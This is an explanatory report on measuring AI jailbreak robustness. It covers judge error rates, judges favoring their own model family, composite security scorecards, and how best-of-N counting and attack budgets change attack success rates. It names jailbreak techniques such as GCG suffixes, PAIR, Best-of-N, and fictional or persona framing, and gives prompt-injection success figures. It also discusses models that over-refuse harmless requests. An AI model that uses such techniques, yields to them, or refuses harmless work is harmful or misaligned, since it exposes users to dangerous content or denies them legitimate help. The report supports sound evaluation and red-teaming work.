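Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the success rate in the human-labeled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. The method gives those verdicts little weight if the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the gap, 14.9 points, was about three times the true difference.

### Judges that err more on some models and attacks

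Security testers have seen uneven judging errors for years. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge often misclassified as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models. Another study found that measured ASRs fell as target models produced longer responses. A plausible explanation is that judges make different errors on long and short texts.

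Judging errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks append strings of nonsense characters to a prompt, and a confused model may reply with something that looks like compliance but contains no real help. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which common judges counted such replies as successes. An attack that produces many of them could look more effective than it is. One team's judge counted replies containing only technical markers, such as the end-of-text marker, as successes until the team filtered them out.

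In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 multi-turn jailbreaks against five models, had two judges score the responses, and compared both judges' scores with human judgments on a sample. The published agreement rates are all consistent with a sample of 149 responses per model.

| Target | ASR, Llama Guard | ASR, GPT judge | Agreement with people, Llama Guard | Agreement with people, GPT judge |
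|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 77% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 79% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 78% | 89% |

Llama Guard rates the DeepSeek model the most vulnerable of the five, while the GPT judge rates it the least vulnerable. The human labels make it fairly clear that the GPT judge is wrong. It disagreed with people on 87 percent of the DeepSeek sample and had no false positives, so every disagreement was a harmful response it had missed. But it matched people better than Llama Guard did on responses from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. Llama Guard's errors were also uneven, with a false positive rate of 60 percent on the DeepSeek model and 2 percent on Llama 3.1, so neither judge would have been a safe choice for ranking all five models.

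### How well judges match people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. Its team ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. People labeled 6,642 of the responses and found 78 percent of them harmless, although an automated judge had flagged every one. The team also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. On undisguised requests, one judge correctly classified 45 percent of a Llama model's responses and 58 percent of a Gemma model's. Averaging several judges' scores helped little because the judges often made the same errors, and on some requests they were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

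These figures come from a sample of responses that one judge had already flagged, so they don't measure a judge's accuracy over a whole test. The sample left out the clear refusals that make up most of a typical run and are easy to classify. But an ASR is calculated from the number of flagged responses, so errors among them directly affect the score.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion. It tested 37 language models as judges, with five styles of prompt, on 534 examples labeled by one person. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the labels when given a suitable prompt. The two studies are compatible because this one balanced its examples and did not limit them to responses that had already fooled a judge, and only 34 of them came from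 jailbreak attempts.

On CAREBench, three judges together reached a kappa of 0.55 against parents' labels, about the same as the agreement between two parents. That may be close to the best possible result for a subject this contested. Better judges alone won't make the scores precise, because the parents who supply the reference labels don't agree on what is harmful.

Even a small change to the rubric can shift a score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to 400 requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. It was the highest of the six every time, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places, including GLM-5 and Sonnet itself. Rewording changed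 the rate by almost 40 percentage points on copyright requests but only about 4 on chemical and biological ones, so a test set with many copyright requests will be especially sensitive to wording. Without human labels, Zhang could not determine which version was most accurate.

Rankings hold up better when the models differ widely. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compared a keyword judge with GPT-4o-mini on 79 models. The two judges gave different ASRs but similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical order). Changing the judge will therefore often preserve the broad order of a long list, but it may reorder models that rank close together. Song and colleagues' results show that a single model can still move from one end of a list to the other.

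### Judges that favor their own family

Many judges are commercial models, and some grade models built by the same company. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting bias on general tasks rather than safety. Judges from four families of open-weight models chose between two answers 9,312 times, and no judge assessed its own answers.

To measure judges' bias toward their own model family, Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges. This avoids mistaking quality for bias, since a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers to other models' answers because they are better. All four families did better with their own judge, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges could more easily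 predict text from their own family, and the estimated effect shrank by 61 percent when the team took this into account.

The bias varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, that older Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low.

Evidence from safety tests is mixed on whether judges favor models from their own company. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18 percent of them safe. The two judges gave Claude Opus 4.5 identical scores. The check covered only 150 responses, so the difference amounts to a dozen responses at most. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of four models from the same companies as the judges,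 its team replaced the related judge with a DeepSeek model and rescored 250 samples. The largest change was 2 points, and none was statistically detectable. Only one of the three judges changed each time, so this result supports using a mixed panel but is weak evidence about a related judge working alone.

Some panels also depend mostly on one judge. CAREBench averages its three judges' ratings, weighting Claude Opus 4.6 at 70 percent, GPT-5.4 at 25 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5 percent. A response fails if the average reaches 1.7, so a rating of 2 from Opus is enough to fail it even if both other judges give the best possible rating of 1. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate of the seven models tested, at 2.3 percent. That result depends heavily on a judge from the same model family, though this isn't evidence of favoritism, since Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to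 match human labels.

### What publishers disclose about their judges

A scorecard should at least name its judge, and some public ones do no more than that. *Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) ranked seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over nine weekly runs. It names its two judges, Claude Haiku and a set of pattern-matching rules, and explains that a rule match overrides Haiku's verdict. It gives no error rates for either judge, and Haiku graded three models from its own family. The top two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, had average ASRs of 3.79 and 4.00 percent. An FPR of 2 percent would account for about half of each score, and a quarter-point difference between the two models' FPRs would be enough to reverse their order.

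Some academic benchmarks disclose more. CAREBench publishes its judges' names, their weights and their agreement with human labels on 1,021 responses from five models. *AURA-Eval* names its panel and reports the test for favoritism. Song and colleagues give agreement and false positive rates for each target separately, which readers need in order to check a ranking. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a program to verify some violations and a judge to assess the remaining cases. Because that judge flags too much, *ScopeBench* also reports a rate corrected for the judge's measured errors. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's two error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, in every comparison, and making a weaker claim if those rates differ much between models.

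## How do scorecards turn attack results into a grade?

The simplest grade is the attack success rate (ASR) itself, and Gray Swan uses something close to it. For its tests of chemical and biological misuse, it reports a one-shot rate, the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. This figure is easy to interpret, but outsiders can't check how difficult or serious the test items are, because Gray Swan keeps them private so that they stay out of models' training data.

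Most other publishers process their results further. They may count some attacks more heavily than others, average several categories into one number, or estimate what a successful attack would cost. Each method involves choices that can change which model ranks first.

### Severity, complexity and the breaking point

F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) argues that a plain ASR is misleading because it treats all attacks as equal, even though they differ in the damage they do and the effort they take. On damage, F5 says that getting past a bicycle lock should not count the same as getting hold of nuclear launch codes. On effort, it points out that a simple request may break one model while another fails only under a coordinated attack by AI agents.

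F5's alternative is the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more secure models. It considers severity, complexity and the "defensive breaking point". Severity is the harm a successful attack would do, so leaking credentials counts for more than answering a trivia question. Complexity is how sophisticated an attack has to be. The defensive breaking point is the easiest way to attack the model successfully and the minimum computing power that requires. F5's *LLM evaluation* describes the breaking point more loosely, as how quickly and under what conditions a model's alignment collapses.

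*LLM evaluation* also says that the company publishes its scoring methodologies, but neither document gives a formula, any weights or the units of the breaking point. If one model scores 93 and another 91, a reader can't tell whether the first failed less often, failed less seriously or was harder to break.

The weights matter because they can decide the ranking. Suppose a test set has 80 attacks with minor consequences and 20 with severe ones. Model A fails 10 of the minor attacks and model B fails 3 of the severe ones. On a plain count, B wins with an ASR of 3 percent against 10. If a severe failure counts five times as much as a minor one, A has 10 penalty points and B has 15, so A wins. The order changes when the weight passes 10/3, or about 3.3. A publisher could turn the penalties into a score out of 100 by comparing them with the largest possible penalty:

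score = 100 × (1 − penalty / largest possible penalty)

| Weight of a severe failure | Largest possible penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 180 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| 10 | 280 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

Model A's score rises by more than six points from the top row to the bottom, although its behavior is the same in every row. The right weight depends on which failures the buyer is most worried about, so more testing would not reveal it. A company that runs a public chatbot may care most about frequent small embarrassments, while a hospital may care most about a single leak of patient records.

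F5's objection to the plain count is still a good one. Counting every failure once is also a weighting, in which all failures weigh the same, and few buyers would choose it deliberately. But a publisher that lists the failures at each level of severity, rather than only the total, lets readers apply their own weights. Other vendors have taken F5's approach. In *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026), Snyk announced a score from 0 to 1,000 that combines the ASR with the potential impact of a successful attack.

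### F5's agentic score and its other columns

F5's second index, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), comes from tests in which AI agents attack a target over a long interaction and learn from their failures. It also runs from 0 to 100 and has three components. Required sophistication is the least ingenuity an attacker needs. Defensive endurance is how long the target holds out. Counter-intelligence is whether a failed attack gives the attacker useful information, such as how the target's filters work. A model that explains its refusals might lose points on counter-intelligence, even though ordinary users may prefer an explanation. F5 does not say how it weights the three components.

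F5 describes the ARS as a measure of a whole AI system, including its document stores and tools, but F5's leaderboard lists models. The score must therefore depend partly on the system F5 builds around each model, and F5's introduction doesn't describe that system.

The leaderboards have three more columns: average performance on ability tests, a "risk-to-performance ratio" and a "cost of security". The second of these is not a ratio. In all ten rows of the August 2026 CASI list from F5 Labs, it matches a weighted average:

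0.6 × CASI + 0.4 × performance

with both figures expressed as fractions of 1. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, had a CASI of 90.56 and a performance of 45.6 percent, which gives 0.73. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost seven points more secure but much less capable, and it got 0.68. A buyer who sorted the list by this column would be accepting a 60–40 trade between security and ability that F5's explanations of the column don't mention.

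The cost of security appears to be a model's price divided by its CASI as a fraction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, $6 divided by 0.974 gives the published 6.16. Every model in that top ten scored about 90 or higher, so the column shows little more than price. F5 Labs itself mixed up these columns in its November 2025 notes, giving the price of Claude Haiku 4.5 as "$0.74/M tokens" when 0.74 was the model's risk-to-performance figure.

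### SPLX's overall scores and its category scores

The testing company SPLX publishes its category scores, so readers can check its overall scores against them. For *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), it ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It tested each model with no system prompt, with a basic one containing generic safety instructions, and with a "hardened" one from its own prompt-hardening product. The security category covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data. Safety covers harmful content, and trustworthiness covers made-up facts, spam and manipulation. Business alignment covers staying on topic, not promoting competitors and not leaking information.

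The table adds the plain average of the categories that SPLX shows for each test. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Trustworthiness | Business alignment | Plain average | SPLX's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 2.26 | 13.57 | – | 1.74 | 5.9 | 11 |
| GPT-5, basic | 43.27 | 57.15 | 100 | 43.06 | 60.9 | 57 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55.40 | 51.57 | 100 | 67.32 | 68.6 | 55 |
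| GPT-4o, none | 81.95 | 20.06 | – | 0.00 | 34.0 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 52.37 | 94.54 | – | 72.03 | 73.0 | 81 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 94.40 | 97.62 | – | 98.82 | 96.9 | 97 |

The overall scores are not plain averages. When SPLX replaced GPT-5's basic prompt with the hardened one, security rose by 12 points and business alignment by 24, while safety fell by less than 6, yet the overall score went down. If SPLX uses a weighted average of the four categories with fixed weights, safety must make up at least about 70 percent of the weight to produce both overall scores. One possible explanation is that SPLX pools all its attacks and most are safety attacks. The post doesn't give the weights or the number of attacks in each category.

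The scores without a system prompt are also hard to interpret because business alignment includes refusing tasks outside the application's domain, and a model with no system prompt isn't told what that domain is. The scores of 0.00 and 1.74 in this category probably reflect the missing instructions more than any weakness of the models.

Composite scores are also easy to misread. In an article, the United Nations University interpreted GPT-5's overall score of 11 to mean that the model had failed 89 percent of security tests. But the overall score combines several categories with unknown weights, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't give the failure rate for security tests. SPLX's security score for that test was 2.26, so if these scores are pass rates, GPT-5 failed about 98 percent of the security tests.

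### RiskRubric's published weights

RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's grading scheme, is more open about its weights. It combines scores for six "pillars" into a number from 0 to 100 and then into a letter from A to F. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, lists the original weights and their replacements:

| Pillar | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
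| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% |

Excessive agency is about whether a system stays within its assigned scope. It replaced reputation, which Catteddu says mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behavior.

Three scores that had little to do with attacks made up 40 percent of the original grade. Sima says the transparency score came from documents such as license terms, the reliability score from repeating prompts to see how much the answers varied, and the reputation score from a model's history. The separate security rating is more useful to readers who mainly want to know how well a model resists attack.

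Modest changes to the weights can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model scores 45 on security and 90 on everything else, and another scores 80 on everything. With a simple weighted average, the first would get 78.75 under the original weights and 81 under the new ones, while the second would get 80 both times. The model with poor security would move from second place to first. If a B started at 80, its grade would also rise by a letter, and a reader who saw only the letters would not know that its score had risen by just 2.25 points.

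Each pillar score combines several indicators. In *RiskRubric*, Reavis (2025) gives the rate at which a model produces misinformation as an example of a safety indicator, measured by comparing the model's answers with trusted references. SPLX counts made-up facts under trustworthiness, so the two schemes' "safety" scores don't cover the same things. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), the risk scores depend on the impact and likelihood of attacks as well as their success rates. The published pillar weights are therefore the last of several layers of weighting.

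The revised scheme allows several organizations to run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. It adds a confidence index based on how many organizations contributed to a score. The index indicates how much testing went into a grade, but two testers could disagree sharply about a model and still raise its confidence index.

### FAR.AI's cost of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI largely avoids severity weights by testing only severe requests, and it measures the attacker's effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 attack techniques. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance by presenting it as a gap in a fictional document. Another 21 add elements such as a persona or an appeal to authority. The rest are 17 ways of transforming the content and 6 kinds of follow-up message. The techniques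 can form more than 100 million valid combinations, all of them static attacks.

The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team eliminated weak attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on half of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, and an attack that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Such an attack is far more useful to a criminal than one that succeeds once by luck, because it works on most new requests of the same kind.

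FAR.AI's headline figure is the money spent on testing a model with random attacks, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, this came to about $58 each for 63 jailbreaks. But a real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of finding the first. In simplified form:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

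The attacker in this model tests each candidate attack on 8 requests and continues only if it looks promising. Confirming that a candidate meets the 75 percent threshold takes another 95 attempts, for a total of 103. If 10 percent of candidates pass the first screen, the average is 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak and each attempt costs 10 cents, the expected cost of finding one is 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 = $87.50. The redundancy factor raises this estimate when the successful attacks are all variations on one idea, because ten versions of the same trick are harder to find than ten different tricks.

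The two measures put the four models in the same order but differ in the details. By the headline measure, Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in the cyber domain, at $24. By the second, cyber was its most expensive domain among those where the team found a universal jailbreak, at $206, and chemical was the cheapest, at $102. Timm and colleagues also varied the second measure's assumptions one at a time, and the order of the models never changed, even though changing the size of the first screen moved the typical cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro between $285 and $3,300. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on any single assumption. F5 and SPLX offer nothing comparable for their scores.

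A cost in dollars also depends on the price of using the model, so it is not the direct measure of safeguard strength that Timm and colleagues call it. A developer that halved its prices would halve the cost of breaking its model without changing its defenses. The gap between models also depends on the type of attacker. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert found only 1.7 times as many.

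For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team found no universal jailbreaks and reported a minimum cost of about $14,200. This figure relies on a rule of thumb that if none of *N* random candidates succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 failures, that limit is about 0.3 percent, so an attacker should expect to need at least 333 candidates. The minimum applies only to random search with this toolkit, so an adaptive attack could be cheaper. The same $14,200 appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the team also found none, which is odd because the formula uses each model's own price per attempt.

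The count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low, because the judge missed 23.6 percent of the successes that people had identified and counted only 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests for its measured rate to reach 75 percent. The required rate is probably lower, since the judge may well miss fewer successes when an attack is strong. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, and the miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3 were similar. But for Anthropic and OpenAI, the human check covered older models and found no real successes, so it couldn't show how often the judge would miss one.

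FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also overstates one result. It describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested." But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

A model can do well on Gray Swan's measure and badly on FAR.AI's. For example, 1 percent of attack methods might work on every request to model C and the rest never work, while every method works on a random 1 percent of requests to model D. Both models have a one-attempt success rate of 1 percent. An attacker would need to try about 100 methods to find one that works on every request to C, but no such universal jailbreak exists for D.

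### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Like a plain ASR, none of these measures of attack resistance directly penalizes over-refusal. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, addresses this by pairing each hostile prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to replicate a crime with a request for a historical account of that crime. A model that refuses both avoids the harm but fails to help with the harmless request. FORTRESS also reports an Average Risk Score (ARS), which is unrelated to F5's ARS.

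The Artificial Analysis Safety Index of December 2026 also counts over-refusal. Any index that combines over-refusal and attack resistance in a single number needs another weight. Suppose model E refuses everything, so it resists 100 percent of attacks and answers no harmless requests. Model F resists 95 percent of attacks and answers 90 percent of harmless requests. With equal weights, F scores 92.5 and E scores 50. If resistance carries 95 percent of the weight, E scores 95 and F scores 94.75, so the useless model ranks higher. Showing the two rates side by side avoids this problem but doesn't produce a single ranking.

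### What a top-ten list leaves out

F5 displays only ten models in each ranking, so a missing model may have come eleventh or last, or F5 may not have tested it. In March 2026, GLM-5 was second to Claude Opus 4.6 on F5's measure of ability but had a CASI of 37.56. That score appeared in the notes below the rankings, not in the table, where someone considering GLM-5 would most likely look.

The lists do not always include the ten highest scores. F5 Labs' notes for May 2026 give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a CASI of 98.43 in April and 98.15 in May. Those scores would have put it first in April and second in May, but it is on neither list. F5 may have removed it to make room for newer models.

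Tenth place isn't a fixed standard either. It required a score of 64.33 in June and 89.79 in August, so a model could improve its score and still drop out of the top ten. Only four models were in both the CASI and ARS top tens in August, and readers could not look up a current ARS for the other six on the CASI list, including Claude Fable 5, which ranked first.

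## When can two models' attack success rates be compared?

A reader can fairly compare two attack success rates (ASRs) when both accurately estimate the same quantity, or quantities with a known relation to each other. Many published rates don't meet this standard. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft make this argument in a position paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Most of their examples come from research that compares attack methods, but the reasoning also applies to scorecards that compare models.

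### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent of patients on standard care. The claim that the new treatment is better concerns future patients, so the trial's figures serve as estimates of survival in a wider population. The claim also assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of "better", although side effects and cost may matter too. If the researchers had counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for standard care, adding patients would not make the figures comparable, because they would be estimates of different things.

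The same goes for a tester who reports an ASR of 40 percent for one model and 65 percent for another. Those figures describe particular responses to particular prompts, while the claim that the first model is safer also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. To pin down what an ASR estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues define a "probabilistic threat model". It consists of success criteria *s*, which settle whether a response really is harmful; a distribution of goals *D*, which gives the kinds of harmful request that matter and their proportions; and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the target. A counting rule then turns the attempts at each goal into one verdict. With a single attempt per goal, the underlying quantity is

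α = Pr[ *s*(L(τ(P); φ); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from *D*

Here α is the chance that the target L, with settings φ, gives a harmful response to the disguised version τ(P) of a randomly chosen request P. A tester has to estimate α using a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of prompts in place of *D*.

A sound comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) needs "conceptual coherence" and "measurement validity". Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two underlying quantities would be good evidence for the claim. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year survival rate fails this test. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own quantity. A judge that errs more on one model than on another undermines validity, and so does a list of prompts that doesn't represent the intended goals. Precise definitions don't guarantee either condition. A tester could define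 a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

### How the counting rule changes the quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a mismatch involves two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 Meta model. Huang and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established method, GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each goal, Huang's team collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one for the judge. GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and refines that string over 500 steps. The team judged one GCG response per goal, produced with the final string.

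The 0.89 is therefore effectively the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single response is. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the extra attempts alone could explain the gap. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two numbers. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way.

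In a follow-up experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random when raised. At higher temperatures, the success rate fell for many prompts, while other prompts went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly canceled out in the average, but even a small chance per attempt often produces at least one success in 49.

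They then sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods, the best of which had reached 88 percent on this model with about 50 attempts. Most of the others were below 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, and results on such an old model are weak evidence about current ones. A jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should still have to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

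Some of those successes may not have been harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), resending unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100 percent of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 50 percent when a model graded the content of the answers, and about 42 percent in an informal review by hand.

The counting rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gives a harmful response 2 percent of the time, whatever the goal, while model B always complies with 10 percent of goals and never with the rest. If attempts are independent, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, gives the best-of-*K* rates below.

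| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 10% |
| At least one success in 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| At least one success in 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| At least one success in 50 | 64% | 10% |
| Two successes in 2 | 0.04% | 10% |

With one attempt, B looks five times as vulnerable as A. From the sixth attempt on, A looks worse, and with fifty attempts its rate is more than six times B's. Both rankings are correct, because a persistent attacker can get most things out of A, while B has a few weaknesses that anyone can exploit on the first try. The last row uses a rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026) that counts a goal as met only if every attempt succeeds. This measures how reliable an attack is, so the rate falls as the number of attempts grows.

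Readers can't convert one kind of rate into another unless they know how the successes are spread over the goals. In Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, the company's co-founder Michael D'Angelo gives an approximate conversion:

*p* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/*K*)

He notes that the formula assumes attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. For model A, it correctly converts the 50-attempt rate of 64 percent to a one-attempt rate of 2 percent. For model B, it converts a 50-attempt rate of 10 percent to a one-attempt rate of 0.2 percent, although the actual one-attempt rate is also 10 percent. Applying B's average one-attempt rate to every goal would wrongly predict that 50 attempts achieve 99.5 percent of goals.

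Real results show the same problem. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a computer through its graphical interface, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, rising to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts would have broken practically all of them, so about a fifth of the scenarios must have been much harder than the rest. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, also used 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded 0.56 percent of the time in coding tests and 0.54 percent in computer-use tests, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios.

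Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, here called *a* and *b*. The average one-shot rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the expected ASR after *N* attempts is

1 − Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *N*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*)]

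where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Take one model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 19 and another with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.9. Both have a one-shot rate of 5 percent, but after 50 attempts the first reaches about 72 percent and the second about 30 percent, because most of the second model's goals have almost no chance of success.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simpler formula, applied to each goal's observed rate, had an average error of 12 points. A publisher that logged every attempt could therefore estimate the ASR for numbers of attempts it had not tested, but few readers have access to such logs. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often defined ASR ambiguously and left its calculation out of the published code.

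Attack success rates with the same name may measure different things. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one variant of an attack works. The paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, an automated jailbreak method, uses the same term for the share of goals on which the single best variant works. If ten variants each worked on a different tenth of the goals, the first definition would give 100 percent and the second 10 percent.

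The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a flaw in one of its own tests. For each goal, the team sent the same prompt 100 times to a model whose settings left almost no randomness, so the hundred attempts were effectively one. Inspecting the responses didn't reveal the problem because each one was genuine.

### Equal budgets and different attackers

A scorecard that tests every model with the same number of attack attempts avoids comparing 392 attempts with 1. Its ranking still depends on the number chosen (as in the example of models A and B) and on who is attacking.

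*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks while limiting how many times each could query the target. With 5 queries per goal on Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a model to search for better prompts had a success rate of 60.5 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt. With 100 queries, Best-of-N had the higher rate, at 96.0 percent compared with 91.5 percent.

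Their results also show GPT-4o and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models changing order between attacks. Under Best-of-N, GPT-4o was the least vulnerable of five targets, with an ASR of 54.5 percent, compared with 71.0 and 92.0 percent for the gpt-oss models. Under PAIR, in which a model rewrites the prompt after each failure, GPT-4o's ASR was 78.5 percent, compared with 30.5 and 41.0 percent for the gpt-oss models. One automated judge scored all the results, so judging errors may explain part of the difference. But the gaps are large, and GPT-4o could quite possibly be safer against one attack and less safe against the other. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the two attacks set different conditions and so define different quantities.

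The same thing happened when Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98 to 75 percent, but GCG's rose from 36 to 67 percent. The PAIR result matters more to a buyer who offers the model only through a chat window, because GCG needs access to a model's internals. However, attackers can sometimes develop such attacks on one model and use them on another.

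Ehghaghi and colleagues also object to fixed attempt budgets. Under a best-of-ten rule, a model that breaks on the first attempt and one that breaks only on the tenth both get an ASR of 100 percent. The researchers propose measuring the computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, much as cryptographers measure the work needed to break a cipher. PAIR's success rates within ten attempts were nearly equal for two Qwen2.5 models, at 99 percent for the one with 0.5 billion parameters and 97 percent for the one with 3 billion. But reaching 50 percent took 15.5 trillion operations for the smaller model and 33.9 trillion for the larger one.

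As with FAR.AI's dollar figures, part of that difference is unrelated to safeguards, because a larger model takes more computing power to run. He and colleagues prefer to count queries, because outsiders can't know how much computing power a closed model uses and because developers limit queries and watch for suspicious ones. But their count leaves out calls to other models, and the attack that needed the fewest queries to the target achieved this partly by making many calls to a second model to rewrite its prompts.

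The attackers' earlier practice against each model must also match. Anthropic's system card compares models on a prompt-injection benchmark using attacks from a red-teaming competition. It marks Gemini 3.1 Pro's results as not directly comparable because the model was one of the competition's targets, so some of the attacks may have been tailored to it.

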